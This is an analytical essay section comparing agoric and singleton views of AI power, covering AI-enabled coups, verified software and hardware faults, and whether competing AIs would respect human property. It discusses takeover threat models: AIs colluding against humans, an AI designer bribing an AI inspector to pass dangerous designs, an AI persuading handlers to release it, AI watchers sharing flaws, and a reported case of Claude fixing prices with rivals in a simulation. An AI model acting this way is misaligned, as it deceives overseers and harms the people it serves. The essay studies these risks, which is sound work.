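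Bostrom distinguished between the number of people who work on a project and the number who control it. Thousands of people work at Anthropic, but under its October 2026 filing to go public, very few people hold most of the control. According to Fortune, the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of directors. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The founders can give away 80% of their wealth, as they have pledged to do, without losing their 50.1% vote. That voting power ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

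There are reasonable arguments for this arrangement. Ordinary shareholders might push the company to release a dangerous model, and the founders and the trust can refuse. But customers, governments and the public have no vote. If Anthropic ever gained a decisive strategic advantage, they would be relying on the good character of a small group, which people on both sides of the old debate said they wanted to avoid.

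Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Most of the earlier debate was about an AI that seizes power for itself. Davidson and his co-authors asked how a few people, or even one person, could use obedient AI to seize a country. They describe three ways this might happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him, and so no longer needs anyone's support.
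- The head of an AI project builds secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few senior people keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

With obedient AI, the plotters need not worry that soldiers or employees will refuse to take part. A coup would also get around Christiano's calculation, because the plotters would take over a state that already had an army and would not have to build one or outproduce the world. Kokotajlo had made a similar point in his review, where he imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it.

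A coup in one country would not create a singleton, because other countries would still have nuclear weapons. But five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so whoever seized the United States would start with a very large lead over everyone else.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to forbid their systems to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers is close to what Foresight's writers wanted, and it works against both a human plotter and a rogue AI. It would work less well if the suppliers all rented computing from the same cloud company or built on the same model.

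### How many leaders each side expected

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that one project would probably make a sudden leap in capability and leave the rest behind. This has not happened. Two companies released proofs of the same theorem within hours of each other, and open-weight models trail the leading models by months. He can fairly reply that his prediction was about an AI that improves itself without much help, and that nobody has built one yet. This reply becomes weaker the longer several companies stay level while AI takes over more of their research.

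Hanson and the agoric writers expected many participants, each doing at most a small part of the work. They correctly predicted that knowledge would spread and leaders would depend on suppliers, but they did not expect five companies to own 71% of the computing power. A newcomer needs billions of dollars to train a frontier model. Christiano's "handful of competing factions" best describes the present, although he meant it as an extreme case for wartime.

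The agoric picture looks better if one counts the people who use AI instead of the companies that build it. Grace pointed out that an AI could be more capable in total than the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because its copies might work for different people with different aims. Millions of people and businesses now direct AI agents for their own purposes. But most of those agents run on a few companies' models and computers, which the companies can change or withdraw at any time.

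## Whether computer security can hold against superhuman attackers

The agoric view needs computers that even a superhuman AI cannot break into, because only the computer enforces property rights between programs. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat security as a prerequisite for everything else they propose. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, and some people to release the systems they build. Once these AIs are released, only the defences of other systems could make them follow agreed rules.

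Yudkowsky's plan depends less on security, because he aimed for an AI that would not want to break out. Miller thinks rigorous engineering can give defenders an absolute advantage. In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024*, he cites seL4, a small operating-system kernel with no known flaws, as evidence.

### Why a program cannot leak what nobody gave it

On most desktop computers, a program runs with all the rights of the person who starts it. A spelling checker can open the user's tax return and send it to a stranger, and often only the programmer's honesty prevents this.

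Capability systems instead use object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use. The word processor would give the spelling checker one capability for the open document and another for a dictionary. The checker cannot leak the tax return because it has no way to refer to it. It also has no capability for the network, so it cannot send the document anywhere. Once it is running, it can get further capabilities only by creating new resources or by receiving them from a program that already holds them.

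The underlying rule, which programmers call "least privilege," is that each program gets only the access its job requires. Suppose a computer has 100 programs and 1,000 files. If every program can open every file, there are 100,000 ways for a program to misuse a file. If each program needs only three files, limiting it to those reduces the number to 300.

All of this depends on the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls every program's access to memory and devices. seL4 is a kernel that grants access through capabilities. It has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for experts to prove mathematically that the code matches its specification. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on these proofs, completed the main set for 64-bit Arm chips, the kind in most phones (Proofcraft 2026). The proofs show that the kernel meets its specification and stops programs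 from changing data or learning information without permission.

The last of these results is roughly that, if the hardware behaves as the model describes, no program running on the kernel can read data it has no permission to read. This applies to every program that anyone could write, including one written by a superintelligence, which is why Peterson and colleagues say that formal security "is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". Similarly, a perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, however clever the opponent is.

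### What the proof leaves out

Yudkowsky objects that a proof covers a model of the machine, and an attacker can look for a way in through something the model omits. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour conversation from 2025, covers seL4 and Rowhammer, a hardware fault that is the best-known example of such a gap.

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in cells packed closely into rows. In 2014 researchers showed that reading the same rows over and over can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, a fault known as Rowhammer. A program might use it to change data it has no capability for, even though the kernel makes no mistake. The seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps whatever programs store in it, so it does not apply to a chip with this fault. Engineers can correct for Rowhammer now that they know about it, but a superhuman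 attacker might find faults that nobody has thought of.

Some security engineers think people greatly exaggerate the threat from Rowhammer. In the eight years after its discovery, dozens of research teams reproduced it, but nobody documented a real attack that used it. The attacker has to run code on the target machine under favourable conditions, so an owner can avoid the problem by refusing to run strangers' code.

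That advice suits a bank but not an agoric market, where strangers' programs rent time on shared machines. Owners could instead give each AI its own computer and let the AIs exchange only messages, though this would cost more. The lack of real attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because criminals have had much easier ways to break in. If verified software closed those off, they would have more reason to attack the hardware.

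Peterson and colleagues accept that the hardware model may be wrong, but they write more about sabotage. A manufacturer could build a hidden trap door into a chip, perhaps on a government's orders, and no proof about software would reveal it. They describe a remedy in which the owner loads an openly designed processor onto reprogrammable chips, using a different random layout for each, so a saboteur could not know in advance which part to corrupt. But this would make computing at least ten times as expensive, and they say a security measure that adds even 3% to costs rarely catches on.

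The proof also doesn't cover the people who run the computer. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence confined to a text conversation might persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues found "this degree of human gullibility" implausible, but they could not rule it out and suggested experiments. Yudkowsky had already tried some in 2002, when he played a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were confident they would not release it, and both released it. He later played three more games, winning one and losing two. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can examine how he persuaded people.

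Good design can limit the damage from persuasion, because people can give away only the access they have. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of persuading each of 20 administrators. If any one of them can open the system alone, the AI has a 64% chance of getting in. If three must agree, its chance falls to about 8%. These figures treat the attempts as independent, but a capable AI would learn from each failure, so the real protection would be weaker.

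A theft in 2016 showed how heavily property among programs can still depend on people. Someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million. Ethereum itself had worked correctly, but its users then switched to a new version in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this "a terrible precedent", because it showed that people could override the system's rules after the fact. But people who lost property to a superhuman thief would probably want that option.

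### Old techniques that few people adopted

According to Peterson and colleagues, the main obstacle to secure computing is adoption. Computer scientists described capability security in 1966, and most of the other necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. Peterson and colleagues think these techniques would be adequate if society could rebuild its computers on them, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry is already built on other designs.

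Individual companies have little reason to switch to more secure software. Attackers mostly go after large targets, so a new company can copy the usual weak security and spend its money on its product. By the time it is large enough to attract attacks, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. Peterson and colleagues doubted that even a disaster would help, because frightened managers would spend more on the familiar methods that had just failed. Their most urgent recommendation, by far, was to use capability-based software for the US electric grid. They cited an estimate from the insurer Lloyd's that a cyberattack on the grid could cost up to $1 trillion.

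They hoped that secure systems would grow within insecure ones and gradually replace them. Personal computers had spread in a similar way, first doing different jobs alongside mainframes and only later displacing them. In 2017 they listed six projects of this kind, none of which the industry had widely adopted.

They also predicted that attack software would learn to find unknown flaws by itself while in contact with its target, probably before AGI arrived, and that existing systems would not survive it. The prediction about attack software has largely come true. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than the company's earlier models at turning flaws in ordinary software into working attacks. Existing systems have survived so far, probably in part because Anthropic gave the model to defenders first.

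### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counts 93,450 software vulnerabilities published that year by November 9, or about 300 a day. A high count does not show that software is getting worse, since a newly discovered flaw may have existed for years. It is also a poor measure of harm. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic that year.

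The slow pace of repairs is more worrying. Under Project Glasswing, the program that gave defenders early access to Mythos, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source projects. VulnCheck compared two versions of the ledger:

| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Over those eight weeks Anthropic added about 215 findings a day to the ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by about two a week. The ledger exaggerates the gap because Anthropic lists findings before telling the people who maintain the software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft find in their own products and fix quietly.

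How quickly a project can respond depends on its staff. Mozilla had more than 100 developers working on the 271 flaws that Mythos found in the Firefox browser, and they fixed them in about two months. In *Myths in R2Land*, the programmer pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one night about radare2, a hobby project with a single maintainer and over a million lines of code. All appeared to be accurate. Reports are not always this good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

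Before Mythos searched radare2, pancake had already fixed everything that OpenAI's tool had found in it earlier that year. Mythos still found hundreds more flaws. This matters for the agoric view because, if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, patching protects software only against attackers whose models are no stronger than the best one that has searched it.

AI can also write the patches, but not reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often blocked one route of attack but left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a patch can pass its tests and still leave the flaw in place.

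### When AI writes the proofs

A proof rules out every flaw of a certain kind, including those that only a stronger model would find. Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

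The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, whereas the new proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs during the work, which took a few weeks.

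EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs on a modelled RISC-V chip, a type much less common than those in ordinary computers. They show that these programs will not crash or misuse memory, but the libraries may still have other bugs.

Two later projects went further in some respects. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering an entire Linux program on x86, the processor design used in most desktop computers and servers. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and authenticates users (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

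Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, or even read the proof, because a small checking program accepts or rejects every step. A superhuman AI with bad intentions could therefore do the work safely if people got the specification right. For Signal, the specification and the description of the chip come to about 26,000 lines, and a mistake in either could make a correct proof worthless. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

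Specialists now see this as the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become so easy to produce that the bottleneck is now choosing the model and the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but points out that verified systems can still have bugs.

Proofs that are easy to produce may also ease the adoption problem. Peterson and colleagues thought society would have to replace its software, but Claude and the DeepMind agents proved things about software that people already use. This is the best recent news for Miller's side. Proofs do not replace capabilities, however, because a flawless spelling checker with access to the tax return and the network could still send the tax return over the network.

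### Cryptography is a different kind of security

A proved kernel protects data inside one computer. Between computers, property rights depend on cryptography, such as digital signatures that show who sent a payment. Most cryptography rests on mathematical problems that nobody has proved are hard. People trust them because clever mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them quickly, so this kind of security does depend on the attacker's intelligence.

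In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the AI model Mythos had helped researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, but lay in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". People had thus relied for years on protection weaker than they believed.

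Replacements already exist. The post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, use different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed a US government call to adopt those standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. This fits the 2017 paper's view that adoption is the obstacle, and shows that a credible threat can speed it up.

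After a switch to quantum-resistant cryptography, smarter attackers could still find weaknesses. Mythos weakened HAWK, which was designed to resist quantum computers. Peterson and colleagues had hoped that blockchains would be the start of a secure computing world, because insecure projects on them lose their money and disappear early. Blockchains have survived many human thieves, but they also rely on cryptography that nobody has proved secure.

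### An experiment that could settle it

If a proof really makes security independent of the attacker's intelligence, stronger models should do no better than weaker ones against the same verified system. Researchers could test this by giving each new frontier model the same task, which is to steal a secret from a computer running seL4. The model could run any program it liked there, and would have months of time and a large budget. Three versions of the test would separate the points in dispute:

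- **A simulated chip that matches the proof's model exactly.** A theft here would mean that the specification, the proof checker or the proof's other software assumptions were wrong, which would count heavily against Miller.
- **An ordinary chip.** If models succeeded only on real hardware, Yudkowsky's Rowhammer objection would be right.
- **An ordinary chip with human administrators.** If models succeeded only here, the weak point would be people, and better proofs would not help.

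One failed attack would prove little, because today's models may be far weaker than a superintelligence. The trend across several generations of models would be more informative. If models became much better at breaking ordinary software but never broke the verified system on real hardware, Miller's case would be strong. If they started to break the verified system too, an agoric order could not rely on software to enforce its property rules.

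Human red teams have attacked seL4 without success, but attacks by the strongest AI models would be a much harder test. Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to run it, since they already test unreleased models against cryptography. Publishing the results would be less risky than publishing their cryptographic findings, because far fewer people depend on seL4 than on the internet's encryption.

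## Whether agents would check one another and leave people their property

Suppose Miller is right that software can stop even a superhuman AI from taking what belongs to someone else. Suppose also that many such AIs exist, with different owners and purposes. People would then live among agents that outperform them at everything but cannot rob them. How well people lived would depend on what they could earn or own, and on whether the AIs kept supporting rules that protect people.

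### Law instead of shared values

At a 2009 workshop after the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, the two dozen experts present mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson, who attended, replied in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that they were overlooking the larger issue. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where their skills were in demand, good things were cheap, and theft and violence were kept down, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values.

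Hanson applied this to two periods. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want able, law-abiding robots as trading partners. Later, when people have few skills worth buying, he compared them to someone choosing a country to retire in, who needs the locals to respect her property but not to share her tastes. He thought that if robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable if not central place in a very rich universe.

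This argument depends on people and AIs living under the same law. An AI that owned a factory would want the law to protect its property from stronger AIs. If the courts let someone take people's land, that AI would have reason to fear losing its factory too. Robbing people would therefore damage a system that every AI relied on. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson recommended that people and robots live intermingled, form alliances that include both, and use institutions that treat them as similarly as possible, so that the two groups would be hard to separate.

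Legal systems have often protected some people's property while allowing other people's to be taken. European settlers in America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while taking land from Native Americans, and this didn't make their own titles less secure. Retirees also have protections that Hanson's comparison leaves out. Many have votes and children, and workers support protecting them partly because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs don't expect to become human.

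*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post answering Hanson, supports him for a different reason. It concedes that a world economy devoted to pleasing you would be far better than one that merely traded with you. But it argues that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a superhuman agent has good values, because they cannot follow its reasoning. They can more easily tell whether it obeys a simple rule. People already judge companies by whether they follow simple rules. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its staff toilet breaks, but not whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values.

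The post limits this argument to a world where, for a long time, no single agent outgrows the rest of society. If the first AI takes control almost at once, only its programmers will have any say, and its values will matter most. Hanson's defender and Yudkowsky agree on this point and differ mainly about how likely such a takeover is.

### What people could sell

Foresight Institute's chapter on AI accepts that AIs may eventually outcompete people at everything. It suggests that trade could still benefit both because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Under this principle, the gains from trade depend on how much of one thing each producer gives up to make another.

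| | Designs per hour | Reports per hour | Cost of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 design |
| Person | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

The AI is far better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to write a report it could produce a whole design, while the person could produce only half a design in the time they take to write one. Both therefore gain if the person trades reports to the AI for anything between half a design and one design each.

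Suppose the person and the AI agree to trade each report for three-quarters of a design. The person spends an hour writing two reports and receives 1.5 designs, where an hour of design work would have produced only one. The AI spends 54 seconds making those designs instead of 72 seconds writing the two reports, so it saves 18 seconds.

Those 18 seconds are the AI's entire gain from an hour of human work. If explaining the job and checking the reports takes longer than that, the AI will write them itself. It will also never trade more than 72 seconds of its own time for the person's hour. The person can therefore earn up to $20 an hour if an hour of the AI's time costs $1,000, but at most 2 cents if competition brings that price down to $1.

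So comparative advantage means people get more with trade than without it, but not necessarily enough to live on. Growing food takes land, which AIs can use too. Suppose the field that feeds one person could instead hold solar panels that power 20 of these AIs, which together would make 2,000 designs an hour. The person's hour of work is worth at most two designs, so the AIs' owners could easily outbid the person for the field, even after paying for the panels and chips.

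In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist whatever happens. Comparative advantage did not protect horses once cars arrived, because a horse's work was not always worth the cost of its hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Hanson had already used the example of horses in his reply to Chalmers, noting that most could not earn enough to live on.

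Hanson and Yudkowsky thus agree that wages may not support people. Hanson's remedy is savings and secure property, which horses never had. People might also keep paying one another for services they want from a human, such as childcare or live music. That could keep many people busy, but they would still need land and energy, which they could count on having only if some people owned some.

### A share of space for everyone

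In 2017 Peterson and colleagues had reached the same conclusion, that people would need capital once their skills lost their value. An economy productive enough to make human skill irrelevant would also grow extremely fast, and capital would earn very high returns. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million within a year. If land prices rose just as quickly, the $4 million would buy only as much land as the $1,000 had at the start, but the investor would have kept up with prices, unlike someone who started with no capital.

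Governments could take capital from its present owners and distribute it to everyone, but those owners would resist. Peterson and colleagues therefore proposed distributing property in space that nobody owned yet. They revived "Inheritance Day" from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a proposal to give everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of all the unclaimed resources of the universe. People would own their shares permanently and could sell them.

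The distribution would happen only once. Afterwards people would provide for their children from their own shares, so a group could not claim more by having more children. Peterson and colleagues also worried that people with no experience of managing capital would make terrible early mistakes. They suggested holding most of each share in trust, as rich parents do for underage children, and handing over the rest at once. One of their models was Poland, where 27 million people received vouchers for investment funds when the government privatised state companies.

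Nobody knows how to define an equal share of space. A small asteroid near Earth might be worth more than a large one far away, and people would disagree about how much more. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but Peterson and colleagues admit that dividing space among everyone is still an unsolved problem. Mistakes would matter less because space is so large. They cite a calculation by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, that one galaxy contains about 50 star systems for every person alive.

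Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario included almost the same scheme, dividing the Solar System only once, into equal shares. In his version a superintelligence would guarantee everyone's share, whereas Drexler relied on active shields. Some guarantee is needed because a deed to an asteroid is worth money only if buyers expect whoever gets there first to honour it, and AIs would probably get there first. Governments would also have to agree on new rules, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space. The shares would provide nothing to live on at first, so people would have to sell or borrow against part of them when they knew least about their value.

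### Racing for what nobody owns

Without such a division, space would go to whoever occupied it first. Peterson and colleagues point out that this wastes resources, because everyone spends heavily on arriving before the others. Hanson explored an extreme case in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), from which Bostrom drew one of his arguments for a singleton. Colonists who reach a star can use its resources to live there or to send out more ships, and those who put the most into ships will reach most of the remaining stars.

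Suppose the resources of one star system can build ten ships, and each ship settles a new system. Two groups start with one system each. The first spends everything on ships and settles ten new systems from each old one. The second keeps half its resources to live on and settles five. After six rounds, the first group has 1,000,000 settlements on the frontier and the second has 15,625, so almost the whole frontier belongs to colonists who have kept nothing for themselves.

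Bostrom described a similar danger that did not require space travel in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). Even without theft or fighting, competition might favour minds that had given up leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness, because these use resources that a rival could spend on growth.

Secure property lets people partly escape the race, since someone who already owns a star system can live there as she likes without competing. Inheritance Day would therefore protect whatever it covered. But the owner may live many light years from her property, and help would take years to arrive if a passing colonist started to dismantle it. Bostrom thought a singleton could solve this problem. The agoric alternative would be defences that travelled with the settlers and watched one another. These defences would have to keep to the original rules for thousands of years with nobody nearby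 to correct them.

### Agreements that leave people out

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky again warns that rival AIs might make a deal without people. He predicts that in a world with 20 superintelligences with different goals, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". The AIs could trust one another's promises by reasoning about one another's code, which people cannot do reliably.

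He thinks Drexler's proposal to use AIs to check other AIs would fail for the same reason. Suppose one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that inspects its designs secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector can verify the commitment, both AIs gain by deceiving the people who set them against each other.

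Yudkowsky's essay about the Sun explains why such AIs would bother with something as small as the Earth. A superintelligence that collected all the Sun's energy would lose about 0.000000045% of it by letting sunlight reach the Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but would not pay unless he wanted to.

This is a good answer to people who expect superintelligences to be generous because space is large, but a weaker one to Hanson, who expects them to obey the law. Arnault does not steal $77 from strangers, even though he would not give it to them. When the gain is so small, even a tiny risk makes theft a bad idea. If taking the Earth's sunlight would raise an AI's income by 0.000000045% but carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a war in which it lost everything, the expected loss would be about twice the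 gain.

Hanson's argument depends on AIs facing some risk that, if they robbed people, they could be robbed next. Verification might remove that risk. If the AIs could prove to one another that they would rob only people, none of them would have to fear being next. Settlers could never give each other such proof. The ability to read code and prove things about it would also sharply distinguish AIs from people, however thoroughly Hanson mixed the two together.

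Yudkowsky does not prove that the AIs would reach this agreement, and two things might prevent it. Companies keep their models secret from competitors, so their AIs might be unable to inspect one another. People could also reward an AI for exposing the plan. Suppose people own 1% of the world's wealth and 20 AIs plan to divide it equally, so that each would get 0.05%. If people promised half of their property to the first AI that informed them, that AI would gain ten times as much as it would from the theft. But it would have to survive retaliation by the other 19 and trust people to pay. The offer would also fail if the AIs had already verified that none of them would accept it.

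### Losing influence with every law intact

People could also lose control even if no one plots to take it from them. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose less by neglecting people.

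Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that earn their money through AI will lobby for laws that favor AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to refuse, much as governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens. Culture may change in the same direction if AI produces most of what people read and watch, and spends more time talking to them than their friends do.

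An ordinary property tax could do a lot of damage in such a world. Suppose a family's only wealth is land, they have no income left after paying for food, and the government taxes the land at 1% of its value each year. They must sell about 1% of their land every year to pay the tax. After 69 years half of it is gone, even though every sale was voluntary and the courts worked properly. Voters could prevent this by exempting family land, but only if governments still had to answer to voters.

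Hanson's retirees face the same difficulty. They moved to a country for its good laws, but the locals can legally change those laws. The objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* is harder for the agoric side to answer than Yudkowsky's, because better security and more honest AIs would not prevent such changes.

The case is less convincing for people who own a lot of capital. Shareholders already control companies without working in them, and good AI advisers could help ordinary people vote and invest more skilfully. But shareholders keep their control because courts enforce it, and at present people staff the courts. Speed also matters, because voters will have many elections in which to notice a change that takes 50 years, but one that takes three years might be over before the second election.

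### Agoric ideas at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind have considered markets as a way to make AI safer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. It uses "permeability" to mean the influence that the sandbox and the outside world have on each other. A completely sealed market could not harm anyone, but it would be useless, since nothing its agents did would reach the people they worked for. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for people to supervise, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

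In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) add a reason for urgency. They think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, each with limited abilities. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could assign the work, another find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends. None of them could have written the report alone. People might not notice when such a network became able to do everything they can do.

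Miller and Drexler would recognise many of the proposed safeguards, such as bonds, reputations and access limited to what each agent's role requires. Agents would also pay for harm they caused to others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee for making searches slower and less accurate for everyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and slow down exchanges between agents but cannot easily see what happens inside one AGI. This is an advantage as long as the overseers can understand what the agents send one another.

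Tomašev and colleagues' market is much less free than the one Miller and Drexler described in 1988. A central directory would link every agent to a legally identified owner, and automatic "circuit breakers" could pause almost all activity. Whoever controlled both would have power over everyone in the market, which raises the old question of who controls the enforcer. They also warn that safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers will pay for safety.

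### What happens when today's agents trade

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested AI agents in a Microsoft simulation of a market, where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

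An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and it was then worth twice the usual price to the customer. For example, a meal that usually cost $20 was worth $40 to her, so she gained $22 if her agent paid $18. If the restaurant lacked the live music she had asked for, the meal was worth nothing to her and she lost the $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the simulation gave each agent the three best matches. But when agents had to search for themselves, customers did worse as the lists of results got longer.

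| Model | Fall in customers' total gain with 100 search results instead of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A human seller who took an hour to reply would do very badly in such a market, even against worse competitors who followed all the rules.

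Newer models may well shop better, but even perfect results in such a market would not show that superhuman agents respect property. The agents in Bansal and colleagues' simulation could search, send messages, make offers, pay and receive replies. They had no way to steal, no land to compete for and no power over the people running the test. An agent may behave honestly under those conditions only because it has no alternative.

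In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested an agent in a small real market by letting Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also gave discounts to people who talked it into them, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

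The shop mostly made a profit in a later phase that used newer models. Anthropic had added a second AI as a manager to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but the manager approved generous treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both AIs were versions of Claude, so they probably shared a tendency to please. This is a small, harmless example of how a shared flaw could make a whole network of AI watchers fail.

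In another trial, Project Deal, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic gave some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. Those with the stronger model got better prices, and the others did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A few dollars matter little in an office sale, but if people depend on agents to manage everything they own, someone with a slightly worse agent could lose a little on every deal for years without finding out.

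### Prices fixed without a word

Collusion is the part of Yudkowsky's argument that is easiest to test with weak agents. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave simulated companies simple programs that learned to set prices by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competition would normally allow. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

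Two such companies earned about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them. With four companies the figure was about 56%. More competitors therefore helped customers, as the agoric view predicts, but four were not enough to restore competition.

Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models also settled on high prices without being told to collude, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In early 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had colluded more deliberately in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses, writing to its competitors and persuading them to fix prices.

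Real markets also provide some evidence. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have started using pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. This evidence is less direct than the simulations because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

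None of these programs was close to superhuman, and each gained at the expense of customers outside the arrangement. This counts against the hope that separate owners and competing interests are enough to keep agents from cooperating against outsiders. It doesn't show that superintelligences would agree to take people's land, which would be a much larger step than overcharging for petrol.

Collusion among agents is also hard to police. Investigators who suspect human companies of fixing prices look for meetings and messages, but Calvano's programs left neither. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in a circle or supposedly independent agents whose prices move together. Honest competitors' prices also move together when their costs change, so an overseer would need to know those costs, and the agents would have an incentive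 to misreport them.

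## Whether a ban on superintelligence prevents a singleton or invites one

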